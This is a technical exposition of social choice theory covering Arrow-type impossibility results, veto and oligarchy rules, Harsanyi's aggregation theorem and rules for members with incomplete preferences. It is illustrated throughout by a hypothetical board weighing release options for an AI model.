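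This is a stronger reason to use the unanimity rule than its simplicity. It is the only rule available to a board that wants transitivity, IIA, equal treatment and respect for agreement. The result also implies what Weymark describes as a trade-off between sharing power widely and having a ranking with few gaps. If each member's preference between two policies were an independent coin toss, two members would agree half the time, three members a quarter of the time, and ten members one time in 512. Real board members agree more often than that, but giving another member a veto can only add gaps.

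### Ties instead of gaps

The board secretary who recorded every disputed pair as "equally good" was using the Pareto extension rule, which Sen had studied. Under this rule, one option ranks above another if at least one member strictly prefers the first and no member strictly prefers the second. Otherwise, the two are tied. The resulting ranking is complete, but its ties need not be transitive, as in the case of L, R and S. Only strict preference is always transitive, a weaker property called quasi-transitivity.

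Allan Gibbard worked out the consequences of this approach in a paper from the academic year 1969–70, published in 2014. If a rule satisfies Arrow's conditions, except that its complete ranking need only be quasi-transitive, it again has an oligarchy, but a disagreement between oligarchs now produces a tie. Sen's rule, in which everyone is an oligarch, is the only one of these rules that treats members equally and satisfies the stronger Pareto condition.

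For choosing a policy, the two approaches are similar. Weymark points out that if no member is indifferent between any two options, oligarchies with the same members leave exactly the same options undominated, whether they record disagreements as ties or as gaps. R, S and P remain undominated on the original board either way. The approaches differ in what the ranking means. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, find gaps more attractive because transitivity seems a more compelling requirement than completeness. The small-improvement test also supports using gaps.

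Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, consider rules whose strict preference is "negatively transitive", meaning that if R does not rank above S, and S does not rank above P, then R does not rank above P. Any such rule that satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition has a dictator, even if its ranking has gaps. The proof replaces every gap with a tie. Negative transitivity guarantees that the new ranking is transitive, so Arrow's theorem applies to it, and the dictator of the new rule is also the dictator of the old one. Relabelling ties as gaps therefore does not avoid a dictator. A rule that satisfies both conditions without a dictator must sometimes produce the pattern that S, R and L produced, in which S ranks above L but R ranks neither below S nor above L.

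One could weaken transitivity further and forbid only cycles of strict preference. A rule could then let a large majority overrule a few dissenters. With four options, cycles are impossible if ranking one option above another requires more than three-quarters of the votes between them, so an assembly of 100 could overrule 24 dissenters but not 25. The required share rises with the number of options, from two-thirds for three options to 99 per cent for a hundred. Holliday and Kelley consider such a threshold impractically high for many votes, but lowering it makes cycles possible again.

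In 1977, Julian Blau and Rajat Deb studied rules that satisfy IIA, never produce cycles, treat the options equally, and never let extra support hurt an option. They showed that if there are at least as many options as members, any such rule gives some individual a veto. This condition holds for a board of three deciding among four policies, and would hold for almost any group deciding among all the possible rules for a chatbot.

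### How much ranking a group can demand

Even if a board accepts many gaps and requires only that the rule always rank at least one pair of options, the oligarchy can have only one member, who is a dictator. If it had more, two of them could rank all the options in exactly opposite orders. They would then disagree about every pair, and the rule would leave every pair unranked. The economist Susumu Cato published this result in 2018.

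In 1968 Yasusuke Murakami weakened the Pareto condition instead, requiring only that, for any two options, some combination of member rankings makes the group rank the first above the second. He showed that a rule that satisfies IIA and always produces a complete and transitive ranking must then have either a dictator or an "inverse dictator", whose strict preferences the group always reverses. So the group must either always respect unanimous strict preferences or always reverse them.

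A later generalisation of Murakami's theorems to rankings with gaps adds a third possibility besides dictators and inverse dictators: the rule leaves a pair unranked whenever all members strictly prefer the same option. For example, a rule could follow Auditor's strict preferences on pairs between which Benefit is indifferent, and leave all other pairs unranked. This rule can put any option above any other, but if every member strictly prefers S to L, Benefit is not indifferent, so the pair stays unranked. Such rules are of little use, and requiring that at least one pair is always ranked excludes them, leaving only dictators and inverse dictators.

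So far the gaps have been in the collective ranking, while each member could rank everything. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, allow members to have gaps too, which requires finer distinctions between kinds of dictator:

- A strong dictator's own ranking, including its ties and gaps, is always the collective ranking.
- A dictator's strict preferences always become collective preferences, but the collective ranking may differ from hers where she has a tie or a gap.
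- A weak dictator can block but not command. If she prefers R to P, the collective ranking either puts R above P or leaves them unranked.

A rule that follows Benefit's ranking and uses Auditor's only where Benefit is indifferent has a dictator but no strong dictator. The unanimity rule has neither, but every member is a weak dictator.

Pini and colleagues then consider rules whose collective ranking may have gaps except at one end, so that either all the undominated options are tied or all the options at the bottom are. They prove that with at least two members and at least three options, any such rule that satisfies IIA and the Pareto condition has a weak dictator. If the members' own rankings are complete, Weymark's theorem implies the stronger result that there is a full dictator, because two oligarchs with opposite rankings would leave all the options unranked against each other, which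 violates the requirement that one end be tied.

It is natural for a board to want the condition on the top. With finitely many options, the condition means that some option is always optimal in Sen's sense, not merely undominated. A board that insists on always having a best policy therefore still faces Arrow's problem, even if it accepts gaps throughout the middle of its ranking.

### Choosing winners and voting strategically

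A board that only wants to choose a policy does not need a full ranking, so Pini and colleagues also study rules that return only a set of winners. Members' rankings may have gaps but no ties. The rules must meet two requirements. If everyone has the same single favourite, it must be the only winner. A winner must also remain one if members change their rankings without lowering it relative to any other option (with a similar requirement for the whole set of winners). With at least two members and at least three options, every rule that meets both requirements has a weak dictator, which here means a member who always has at least one of her undominated options among the winners.

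This is less troubling than it sounds, because a rule can have both properties and make every member a weak dictator without making anyone a dictator. One such rule declares every member's favourites the winners. For Benefit, Auditor and Sceptic, it returns R, S and P, so the board is no closer to a decision.

Similar results hold for strategic voting. In 1973 Gibbard proved that if a rule always picks a single winner, can pick any of three or more options, and never lets a member get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking, it has a dictator. Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently. When a rule can pick several winners, successful manipulation first has to be defined. Suppose a member cannot rank R against P. If her misreport changes the winners from P alone to both R and P, Pini and colleagues count it as successful manipulation, because the new winner is not worse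 for her than the old one. They do not count a change from both to P alone. Researchers disagree about the best definition, but under this one, any rule that is immune to manipulation and can make each option the sole winner has at least one weak dictator.

### When majorities do not cycle

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every combination of member rankings. Majority voting can be transitive for some of these combinations. Sen's condition, called value restriction, requires that in each set of three options, at least one is never ranked best of the three by any member, never ranked in the middle, or never ranked worst.

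Benefit, Auditor and Sceptic violate the condition because each policy appears once in every position. If Safety, who ranks P, S, R, replaces Sceptic, S is no longer anyone's worst policy and the condition holds. S now beats both P and R, and P beats R, each by two votes to one, so the majority ranking is S, P, R instead of a cycle. The unanimity rule would still leave all three unranked.

Pini and colleagues extend the result to members whose own rankings have gaps. Their version of majority rule puts R above S only if the members who prefer R outnumber those who prefer S or cannot rank the pair. This rule is transitive if value restriction holds for every way of filling in the members' gaps. The condition is demanding. If the third member of the board cannot rank R, S and P against one another, one way of filling in her gaps is Sceptic's ranking, which recreates the cycle. The condition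 is therefore most useful when members have few gaps and broadly similar outlooks.

At the other extreme, majority rule also works if members rank very little. Any two majorities share at least one member. If one majority prefers R to S and another prefers S to P, somebody must therefore rank R above S above P. If no member ranks three options in a row, the collective ranking cannot do so either, and it contains neither cycles nor failures of transitivity. (The condition that Pini and colleagues state is slightly narrower.)

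A board can check whether its members meet one of these conditions, but it cannot assume in advance that they will. Holliday and Kelley object that no institution could put a rule in its constitution voiding any vote whose ballots lack the right mathematical structure.

### Is a universal veto an escape?

Giving everyone a veto escapes Arrow's theorem, because the unanimity rule has no dictator and satisfies every condition except completeness. But Gibbard called a system of vetoes "a terrible way to govern a large group". If few people have a veto, they can impose whatever they agree on, and if many do, the slightest controversy paralyses the group. Holliday and Kelley, however, allow that the unanimity rule may suit some small committees that value unanimity and can reach it.

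The unanimity rule is more convincing as a way of discarding options, such as L on the original board, than as a way of choosing one. Any finite list will have at least one undominated option left. But although the members have equal power over the ranking, they have very unequal power over the outcome, because the model stays unreleased while they are deadlocked. That amounts to choosing P, which is Sceptic's favourite policy and Benefit's least favourite.

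An obvious way to soften the veto is to let members block a ranking only if they prefer the opposite, so that a member who cannot rank S against L does not block those who can. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto 2025) shows that even a cautious version of this rule can produce cycles. That version ranks one option above another if all members but one prefer it and the remaining member does not prefer the opposite. A cycle can arise with only two members. Suppose one prefers S to L and P to R, the other prefers R to S and L to P, and neither can rank any other pair. The rule then ranks R above S, S above L, L above P and P above R.

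Duddy and Piggins let collective preference come in degrees. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which a committee prefers one option to another is the share of members who prefer it. A lone dissenter can keep this degree below 1 but cannot reduce it to 0. Whether the rule counts as transitive depends on how transitivity is defined for degrees, and under some definitions each oligarch again has a full veto. The rule distinguishes a near-consensus from an even split, which the unanimity rule cannot do. For Benefit, Auditor and Sceptic, however, the collective preference is for R over S, S over P and P over R, each to degree two-thirds, so the board still has to break a cycle.

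Holliday and Kelley think the better response is to weaken IIA, and the cycle shows why. A second board might have Benefit and Sceptic both ranking R, S, P and Auditor ranking S, R, P. R then beats S by two votes to one, and ranking R above S seems reasonable. The same members prefer R to S on the original three-member board, so IIA requires the same collective ranking of that pair there. But the three policies are in symmetrical positions on the original board, so a rule that treats members and policies equally cannot put R above S without also putting S above P and P above R. IIA therefore forces the rule to withhold a verdict on R and S on the second board as well, even though that board has no cycle. Voting methods such as the Borda count avoid this by letting the ranking of R and S depend on where members place P.

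## Weighted sums of utilities when members are undecided

The Borda count uses only the order in which members rank the options. Preferences over lotteries contain more information. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that if both the members and the group rank lotteries by expected utility, the group can rank everything without a dictator, but it has to add up its members' utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

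Harsanyi assumed that one utility function, u₀, represents the collective ranking of lotteries, just as one function represents each member's ranking. He linked them through Pareto indifference, the condition that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions:

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ

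The numbers θ₁ to θₙ are the members' weights, and γ is a constant that does not affect the ranking. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, which would make the group count a member's gain as a loss. No weight needs to be negative if the group also ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does.

The two-member board shows why. Each lottery has a pair of numbers, Benefit's expected utility and Safety's. Staged release (S) has the pair (7, 6), and a fair coin toss between release now (R) and a pause (P) has (5, 5). By Pareto indifference, two lotteries with the same pair are equally good for the board, so the board's utility depends only on the pair. Mixing two lotteries at even odds averages their pairs, and because the board ranks by expected utility, it also averages the board's utilities. At other odds, both averages are weighted by those odds. Only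 a weighted sum of the two numbers, plus a constant, has this property.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Equal weights rank S first, but giving Safety a weight of 3, which is equivalent to tripling its column, ranks the pause first. A board using either set of weights satisfies Harsanyi's conditions.

Harsanyi took his result as an argument for utilitarianism. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) recounts how Sen and others objected. The objection has some force, because Benefit's 7 for S comes from a comparison of gambles and need not measure how well off Benefit would be under S. The weighted sum may therefore not be total well-being.

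Another limitation is that the theorem applies to only one combination of member preferences at a time. If Safety changes its mind about limited release (L), the board could switch to quite different weights. Mongin addressed this by studying rules that cover every possible combination of utility functions and satisfy IIA. Such a rule must use the same weights in every case, and if it treats members alike, it must use the plain sum. This does not contradict Arrow, because Mongin's rules depend on the utility numbers themselves. Under these rules, tripling Safety's column counts as a real change in how much Safety cares, so someone must first decide how the members' scales compare.

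The result also holds approximately under small violations of its assumptions. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if a group violates the Pareto conditions by at most a fixed amount, its utility function lies within half that amount of some weighted sum of its members' utilities.

### Members with several utility functions

Now suppose Safety has not decided how much protection audits give. Its score for S could be anywhere from 6 to 8, and its other scores stay the same. Safety's preference then corresponds to a set of utility functions, and Safety ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. For example, Safety scores a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of P and a 30 per cent chance of R at 7, so it cannot rank that lottery against S.

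Danan and colleagues extended Harsanyi's theorem to groups like this, in which the members and the group itself may each have a set of functions. If the group ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, then every function in the group's set has the form

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where no weight is negative and each uᵢ comes from member i's set. To build one of the group's functions, one draws a single function from each member and adds them up with some weights. The group then ranks a pair only if all the functions it has built agree. The same mathematics applies if Safety has made up its mind and the person collecting the board's views has found out only that its score for S lies between 6 and 8.

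When each member's set has finitely many corners, the extension follows from Harsanyi's theorem by a trick that Danan and colleagues mention in a footnote. Here the trick replaces Safety with two artificial members who have complete preferences, one who scores S at 6 and one who scores it at 8. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the enlarged board. If a weighted sum gives each artificial member a weight of ½, merging them again gives Safety a weight of 1 and a score of 7 for S, which is within its range.

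The general proof uses the cones of acceptable changes. The group has to accept any change that all members accept, so its cone contains the overlap of theirs. A larger cone is compatible with fewer utility functions, so every function compatible with the group's cone is also compatible with the overlap. The functions compatible with the overlap are the weighted sums of the members' functions and the limits of such sums. The limits matter only in unusual cases, such as an example where one member has a disc of utility functions and the group's function is a limit that no weighted sum equals. Approaching that limit requires ever larger weights on two members whose utility functions almost cancel. This cannot happen if every member's set of utility functions has finitely many corners.

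The theorem leaves open how many sums the group includes. A board could include only one, for example with equal weights and Safety's score of 6 for S. Its ranking would then be complete even though Safety's is not, because the board has in effect decided for Safety which score to use. Alternatively, the board could include every sum with non-negative weights, which is the unanimity rule. The collective ranking can then have more gaps than any member's, as it did on the original board.

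The stronger Pareto condition also matters more when members are undecided. If no member is undecided, Harsanyi's theorem with Pareto indifference alone at worst allows negative weights for some members. An undecided member is rarely exactly indifferent, so Pareto indifference rarely applies, and the group may give positive weight to one of her utility functions and negative weight to another.

### Weights that depend on a member's view

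Danan and colleagues show that such a group cannot always be described by a range of acceptable weights and, separately, a range of acceptable functions for each member. Their example has four outcomes and two members, the second of whom is undecided between functions a and b.

| Outcome | First member | Second member, a | Second member, b | Group, using a | Group, using b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
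| x | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −½ |
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 | ¾ | ¼ |
| z | 0 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¾ |
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the group uses a, it gives the first member a weight of ¾ and the second ¼. When it uses b, it reverses the weights. Both columns are weighted sums of the permitted kind, but the group does not accept the reversed weights together with a. This exclusion affects the group's preferences. The group prefers y for certain to a lottery that gives x with probability ⅔ and w otherwise, because y scores ¾ and ¼ on its two functions, while the lottery scores ⅔ and −⅓. On the excluded combination, y would score ¼ and the lottery ⅔, so including it would create a gap, with neither option preferred.

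A board might want such a rule because it thinks Safety deserves more say if Safety concludes that accidents would be catastrophic than if Safety concludes that they would be minor. But then anyone stating the board's weights would also have to state which of Safety's views they go with.

Requiring independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) across different combinations of member preferences separates the weights from the utility functions. But it also forces the group to use every combination of its members' functions, so the group can no longer narrow the gaps in its preferences by choosing among them. In 2015, Danan and colleagues left open the problem of finding a weaker condition that would keep the separation and still allow the choice.

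### Respecting members who reserve judgment

If the board can discard functions, it can produce rankings that no member supports. For example, Benefit prefers S to the 70–30 lottery over P and R, 7 to 3, and Safety cannot rank them. If the board gives Benefit a weight of 0.05 and Safety 0.95, and uses only Safety's score of 6 for S, then S scores 6.05 and the lottery 6.8. The board therefore prefers the lottery, although neither member judges it at least as good as S. The Pareto condition does not prevent this, because the members do not agree that S is better.

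In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) propose the Pareto* principle, under which the group does not judge p at least as good as q if no member does. The board may therefore prefer S to the lottery or leave the two unranked, but it may not prefer the lottery.

They prove a counterpart to the earlier theorem, assuming that some outcome is better than another according to every function of every member, as S is better than L on the board. Pareto* then holds exactly when, for every way of drawing one function from each member, the group's set contains some weighted sum of the functions drawn. The weights can differ from one draw to the next. Danan and colleagues had shown that each of the group's functions must be a weighted sum of the functions in some draw, and Pareto* adds that every draw must yield at least one of the group's functions.

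If all the members are undecided in exactly the same way, the two conditions together make the group undecided in that way too. Under the standard Pareto condition alone, a board whose members were all undecided between the same two outlooks could adopt one and drop the other. Kurata and Nakamura also consider a weaker condition, which only forbids the group from ranking q at least as high as p when every member strictly prefers p. Under a mild technical assumption, this weaker condition requires only one of the group's functions to be a weighted sum of one draw.

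Pareto* seems reasonable when members have finished thinking. It is less compelling when a member is undecided only because it lacks information that the board already has. If Safety cannot rank the lottery against S because it has not seen an audit report, and the report is damning, the board may have good reason to prefer the lottery.

All of these theorems take the probabilities of the outcomes as given. When members may also disagree or be undecided about probabilities, Pareto conditions can force a group to ignore some of its members, as *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) and *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) show.

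### Adding utilities that are lists of numbers

No committee of utilities could represent the regulator who cared about benefits only when two policies carried exactly the same risk, because her preferences violated continuity. In *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem that covers people like her. It assumes mixture independence but neither completeness nor continuity. The utility of an option becomes a vector, which in simple cases is a list of numbers. The regulator's list would have safety first and benefit second, and she would compare lists the way a dictionary orders words.

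Vectors can also combine this kind of priority with gaps. In one of their examples, a person cares about fame, love and money, and the utility of a bundle is the list

(⅔ fame + ⅓ love, ⅓ fame + ⅔ love, money).

She ranks one bundle at least as high as another if neither of its first two numbers is lower, and money counts only when both are equal. One unit of fame scores (⅔, ⅓) on those numbers and one unit of love scores (⅓, ⅔), so she cannot rank them. Two units of fame score (1⅓, ⅔), so she prefers them to one unit of love. No amount of money makes up for losing any fame.

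If a finite group satisfies four Pareto conditions, one can choose the members' vectors, with any weights already included, so that their plain sum represents the collective ranking. Three of the conditions are familiar. The group is indifferent between two options when all members are, weakly prefers one when all members do, and strictly prefers it if at least one of those members does. The fourth, in its simplest form, requires the group to leave two options unranked if one member cannot rank them and everyone else is indifferent between them. This removes some of the freedom that Danan and colleagues allow, because the board can no longer rank two options that Safety cannot rank when Benefit is indifferent between them.

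Summing utilities as vectors can leave some options unranked. If we write Benefit's utility for S as (7, 0) and Safety's as (0, 6), the sum is (7, 6). Comparing such sums entry by entry is the unanimity rule, which doesn't rank two options when members disagree about them. McCarthy and colleagues show that a very wide range of collective rankings, including this one, have the form of a sum.

### Danan's impossibility theorem

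With complete member preferences, Mongin could add IIA to Harsanyi's conditions and still obtain a weighted sum. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, tries the same with undecided members and gets an impossibility. He considers rules that produce a collective ranking for every combination of the members' sets of utility functions, and shows that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

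- Pareto indifference, which now applies when every function of every member scores two options equally.
- IIA: the collective ranking of two options depends only on the scores that the members' functions give those two.
- Completeness of the collective ranking.
- Mixture independence of the collective ranking.
- Non-triviality: the group is not always indifferent between everything.

The only rule that satisfies the first four declares all options equally good, whatever the members think. The proof uses the range of each member's utility differences. On the board with an undecided Safety, Benefit scores S exactly 1 higher than L, while Safety scores S between 1 and 3 higher (6 − 5 to 8 − 5).

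1. *The names of the options do not matter.* Pareto indifference and IIA imply that the ranking of any two options depends only on the scores that members give them.
2. *Only differences matter.* With mixture independence, the ranking depends only on each member's interval of differences, here from 1 to 1 for Benefit and from 1 to 3 for Safety.
3. *Narrowing the intervals preserves a ranking.* If the group ranks one option at least as high as another when members are very undecided, it still does so when their intervals shrink to any part of the original ones.
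4. *Widening the intervals produces a tie.* Stretch Benefit's interval to run from −1 to 1 and Safety's from −3 to 3. The differences in favour of S are now the same as the differences in favour of L. Completeness requires the group to rank at least one of them as high as the other, and by step 2 it must then do the same in reverse, so they tie.
5. *The tie carries over to the original board.* The original intervals lie inside the widened ones, so by step 3 the group is indifferent between S and L there too.

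Every utility function of both members ranks S above L, yet the rule still ties them. The same argument works for any two options and any members, so the rule ties all options.

A small case shows how step 3, the surprising one, comes about. Suppose Benefit is indifferent among three options, x, y and z, and Safety is undecided among three functions and their averages.

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
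|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Safety's utility difference between x and y ranges from −1 to 1, and so does its difference between y and z. By the argument in step 4, the group ties both pairs, so by transitivity it also ties x and z. But Safety's difference between x and z ranges from 0 to 2, so Safety prefers x and nobody prefers z. Safety's doubts about the two neighbouring pairs partly cancel when x and z are compared directly, and a rule that considers one pair at a time cannot use that fact.

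A board could avoid the problem by always using the average of Safety's utility functions, which would give it one function per member to add up. However, the average can depend on how Safety scores options other than the ones being compared, so the board would violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The weighted sum is still utilitarian, so Danan's theorem allows utilitarianism only if the board gives up IIA.

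Danan shows that the impossibility remains even if IIA applies only when all members except one are indifferent between everything, provided Pareto indifference is somewhat stronger. Relative utilitarianism rescales each member's utilities so that her worst option scores 0 and her best scores 1, and then adds them. It satisfies this weaker version of IIA when members' preferences are complete. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives relative utilitarianism from axioms that relate different combinations of complete preferences. Danan's result means that the method has no direct extension to undecided members that satisfies the other conditions.

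### Unanimity over a weight set

Danan then drops one condition at a time. Without completeness, the group can keep mixture independence, IIA and continuity, and respect every weak preference that all the members share. Apart from the trivial rule, the only rules that do this use a weight set Θ, the range of relative weights that the group regards as acceptable. They rank x at least as high as y exactly when

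Σ θᵢuᵢ(x) ≥ Σ θᵢuᵢ(y) for every θ in Θ and every choice of uᵢ from each member's set.

The weights in each θ add up to 1, and the average of any two weightings in Θ is also in Θ. Each such rule has exactly one weight set. If Θ contains all possible weightings, the rule is the unanimity rule. If Θ contains a single weighting and all members are decided, the rule is Mongin's weighted sum. Between these extremes, a smaller weight set leaves fewer pairs of policies unranked, though determining how small it must be to single out one policy takes some work.

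Even when the board agrees on the weights, some options can remain unranked. Suppose the weights are ¼ for Benefit and ¾ for Safety. P scores 7.5, but S scores anywhere from 6.25 to 7.75, depending on what Safety thinks of audits. P and S stay unranked until Safety decides. Because the rule uses every combination of the members' utility functions, it cannot be applied to just the convenient end of Safety's range, and it also satisfies Pareto*.

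A weight set smaller than the full range needs a comparison between the members' scales, just as the utilitarian sum does.

### The max-min rule

A board that must always have an answer can keep completeness and give up mixture independence. Danan replaces the latter with two weaker axioms. Mixing two options with a third must preserve their ranking if the third is egalitarian, meaning that every function of every member gives it the same score. And if the group is indifferent between two options, a fair coin toss between them must be at least as good as either, which is a form of aversion to inequality. Together with IIA, continuity and respect for unanimous weak preferences, these axioms lead to the max-min rule. It scores each option by

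V(x) = min over θ in Θ of Σ θᵢ · min over uᵢ in Uᵢ of uᵢ(x),

where Uᵢ is member i's set of functions. In words, take each member's lowest score for the option, and combine these scores using whichever acceptable weights give the lowest total.

If all weights are acceptable, the least favourable weighting puts all the weight on the member that gives the lowest score, so the rule becomes maximin. On the original board, maximin again ranks S first, with a score of 6. This would not change if Safety were undecided, because 6 is the bottom of its range.

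However, the board can do better than S by choosing a lottery with a 1/11 chance of P and a 10/11 chance of S. Benefit's expected utility is then 10/11 × 7, and Safety's is 10/11 × 6 + 1/11 × 10. Both are about 6.36, so the lottery scores about 6.36, above both S and P. Under S, Safety's utility is slightly lower than Benefit's, and a small chance of a pause makes the two equal.

This directly violates mixture independence. The board ranks S above P, so replacing a 1/11 chance of S with a 1/11 chance of P should make things worse, but the rule counts it as an improvement. It also violates Negative Dominance, because the board prefers the lottery to S even though S is at least as good as anything the lottery can produce. The board's ranking has no gaps that could explain this preference.

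The board would also have trouble carrying out its choice. If the draw comes up P, which scores 0, the board will want to overrule it if S, which scores 6, is still available. If the draw comes up S, the board will want to draw again, because it still prefers the lottery to S. It can follow through only by binding itself beforehand or by considering the chances each member had when judging the result.

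The second option has a respectable defence. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem on the grounds that tossing a coin between two people with equal claims can be fairer than favouring one of them. Mixture independence rules this out because it implies that a toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either. Under the max-min rule, R and P both score 0 and a fair toss between them scores 5. Someone who agrees with Diamond may welcome that result and have a reason to accept whichever policy the coin picks. The argument seems weaker for the 1/11 lottery. There, the board already has a policy that both members like fairly well, and it risks Benefit's worst outcome to remove a one-point difference.

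Members' well-being is also harder to compare when they are undecided. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, point out that incomplete preferences determine a person's well-being only up to an interval, and that any method of turning intervals into a complete ranking involves a normative choice. Under S, Benefit scores 7 and Safety between 6 and 8, so their preferences don't determine who is worse off. The max-min rule decides by giving each member the lowest score her functions allow. It does this separately for each option, so a member's scores may not match any single function she considers reasonable.

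### Consulting unanimity first

Completeness lets a group decide every case, and mixture independence keeps its decisions coherent. Danan suggests that a group could use two rankings, one for each purpose. The group would first apply unanimity over its weight set, and if that left two options unranked, it would use a complete ranking.

He links the complete ranking to the unanimous one by two conditions. First, if the unanimous ranking puts x at least as high as y, the complete ranking must do so too. Second, if the unanimous ranking does not put x at least as high as an egalitarian option y, the complete ranking must put y at least as high as x. On the original board with all weights acceptable, a fair toss between R and P is egalitarian, since it scores 5 for both members. The unanimous ranking cannot compare R with the toss, so the board prefers the toss or is indifferent. Together with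 some of the earlier axioms, these conditions make the complete ranking the max-min rule, with the same set of weights as the unanimous ranking. He does not assume aversion to inequality as a separate axiom, but the second condition has much the same effect, because it favours the egalitarian option whenever the unanimous ranking cannot compare the two.

Checking unanimity first can break ties that max-min leaves. Suppose a new version of the staged release raises Benefit's score from 7 to 9 and leaves Safety's at 6. Max-min scores both versions at 6, but unanimity over all weights favours the new version, so the board adopts it without reaching the second stage. Unanimity does not rank S against the 1/11 lottery, however, so the second stage still chooses the lottery, and the same problems follow. The two-stage rule therefore limits the incoherence to cases that unanimity leaves open, but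 these are most of the cases for this board.

A weaker link between the two rankings allows the board to be less pessimistic. In that case, the complete ranking scores each option by

α · min over θ of Σ θᵢ min uᵢ(x) + (1 − α) · max over θ of Σ θᵢ max uᵢ(x),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the max-min rule, and lower values give more credit to the most favourable weights and functions. With all weights acceptable on the original board, S scores 7 − α, L scores 6 − α, and R and P each score 10 − 10α. S comes first if α is above one-third. Below that, R and P tie for first place, because each is somebody's favourite and the rule pays little attention to the member who loses.

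The board's members may well disagree about α, since it reflects how much they dislike inequality, but they need not settle on one value. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, study incomplete collective rankings for situations such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. Under the same approach, the board would rank one policy above another only if it comes out higher for every value of α that members find reasonable. If they all put α above one-third, S beats each of the other three policies without any further agreement.

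## When a committee singles out one policy

If one policy wins under all the weights the board regards as acceptable, the board does not need to settle on exact weights, just as it does not need to settle on an exact α. How precise the agreement must be depends on the policies as well as on the members.

### A common best option

A committee can single out one policy without using weights. The unanimity rule recommends S (staged release) if every member ranks it first or joint first and no other policy ties with it for every member.

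The original board fails this test because R (release now) is Benefit's favourite and P (pause) is Safety's. New information could change that. Suppose a trial shows that an unaudited release would probably end in a recall, and that audits catch the fault that worried Safety most. Benefit lowers its score for R from 10 to 6, which makes S its favourite. Safety raises its score for S from 6 to 10, level with its unchanged score for P. The unanimity rule now recommends S.

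If a member is undecided, all of its utility functions must pass the test. If Safety still takes its old score of 6 for S seriously alongside the new one, P is again unranked against S, and the trial has only partly succeeded. Removing options can also create a common best option, for example when only S and L (limited release) are on the agenda, but then whoever sets the agenda may in effect choose the policy.

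### How much the weights can vary

Let w be the weight on Benefit's utility and 1 − w the weight on Safety's. Each policy's weighted score is then a function of w.

| Policy | Weighted score | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10w | w is at least 2/3 |
| S | 6 + w | w is between 4/11 and 2/3 |
| L | 5 + w | never |
| P | 10 − 10w | w is at most 4/11 |

S beats R when 6 + w > 10w, which means w < 2/3, and it beats P when 6 + w > 10 − 10w, which means w > 4/11. The board therefore has a determinate recommendation, S, if all its acceptable weights lie between 4/11 and 2/3. S ties with P at 4/11 and with R at 2/3, but the recommendation is still S if the board accepts these weights along with one between them.

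In terms of exchange rates, one unit of Benefit's utility may count for as little as 4/7 of a unit of Safety's or as much as 2 units. The highest rate is three and a half times the lowest, so rough agreement can be enough if it falls within this range. Suppose the board agrees that a unit for Safety counts at least as much as a unit for Benefit and at most twice as much, so that w lies between 1/3 and 1/2. At w = 1/3, P scores 6⅔ and S scores 6⅓, while at w = 1/2 S is ahead, so the two are unranked. The board has still eliminated R and only has to choose between P and S. S would win if the members could lower the upper limit from 2 to 1¾.

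The board only has to check the ends of its range, because each score changes linearly with w. With three or more members, the weight set may be a polygon or a polyhedron, and checking the corners is enough.

Indecision within Safety can narrow the range of weights for which S wins. Suppose Safety also considers a milder outlook, with scores of 4 for R, 6 for S, 5 for L and 7 for P. Under this outlook, R scores 4 + 6w, S scores 6 + w and P scores 7 − 7w, so S beats R only if w < 2/5 and beats P only if w > 1/8. S must win under both outlooks, so only weights between 4/11 and 2/5 remain. Equal weights no longer work, because R scores 7 and S scores 6.5 under the milder outlook.

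This happens because Safety's best and worst policies are only 3 points apart under the milder outlook, instead of 10, so Benefit's gain from immediate release outweighs Safety's loss more easily. Safety has not become keener on R, since both outlooks rank the policies P, S, L, R, and the milder one puts S slightly closer to P. Stretching the milder scores to run from 0 to 10 would restore the full range from 4/11 to 2/3. The board therefore has to compare Safety's units with Benefit's separately under each of Safety's outlooks. The range stayed the same when Safety was undecided only about whether S deserved 6 or 8, because the calculation already used the lower score.

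A board whose weights straddle a limit could pick the policy that is best for the largest share of weights, but that choice would also depend on the scales. On the original scores, P is best for 36 per cent of the values of w, R for 33 per cent and S for 30 per cent. Halving all of Safety's scores makes R best for 50 per cent, S for 28 per cent and P for 22 per cent.

S is the best choice over a range of weights because it sits at a corner of the board's frontier. Pivato (2010), in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes the general case for two people. Each option is a point on a graph, with one person's utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, and the best available points form a frontier. An option on a smooth stretch of the frontier is undominated exactly when the slope there lies within the range of acceptable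 exchange rates. On the board's frontier, moving from P to S lowers Safety by 4 and raises Benefit by 7, a slope of 4/7. Moving from S to R lowers Safety by 6 and raises Benefit by 3, a slope of 2. S is therefore the best choice at every rate between 4/7 and 2.

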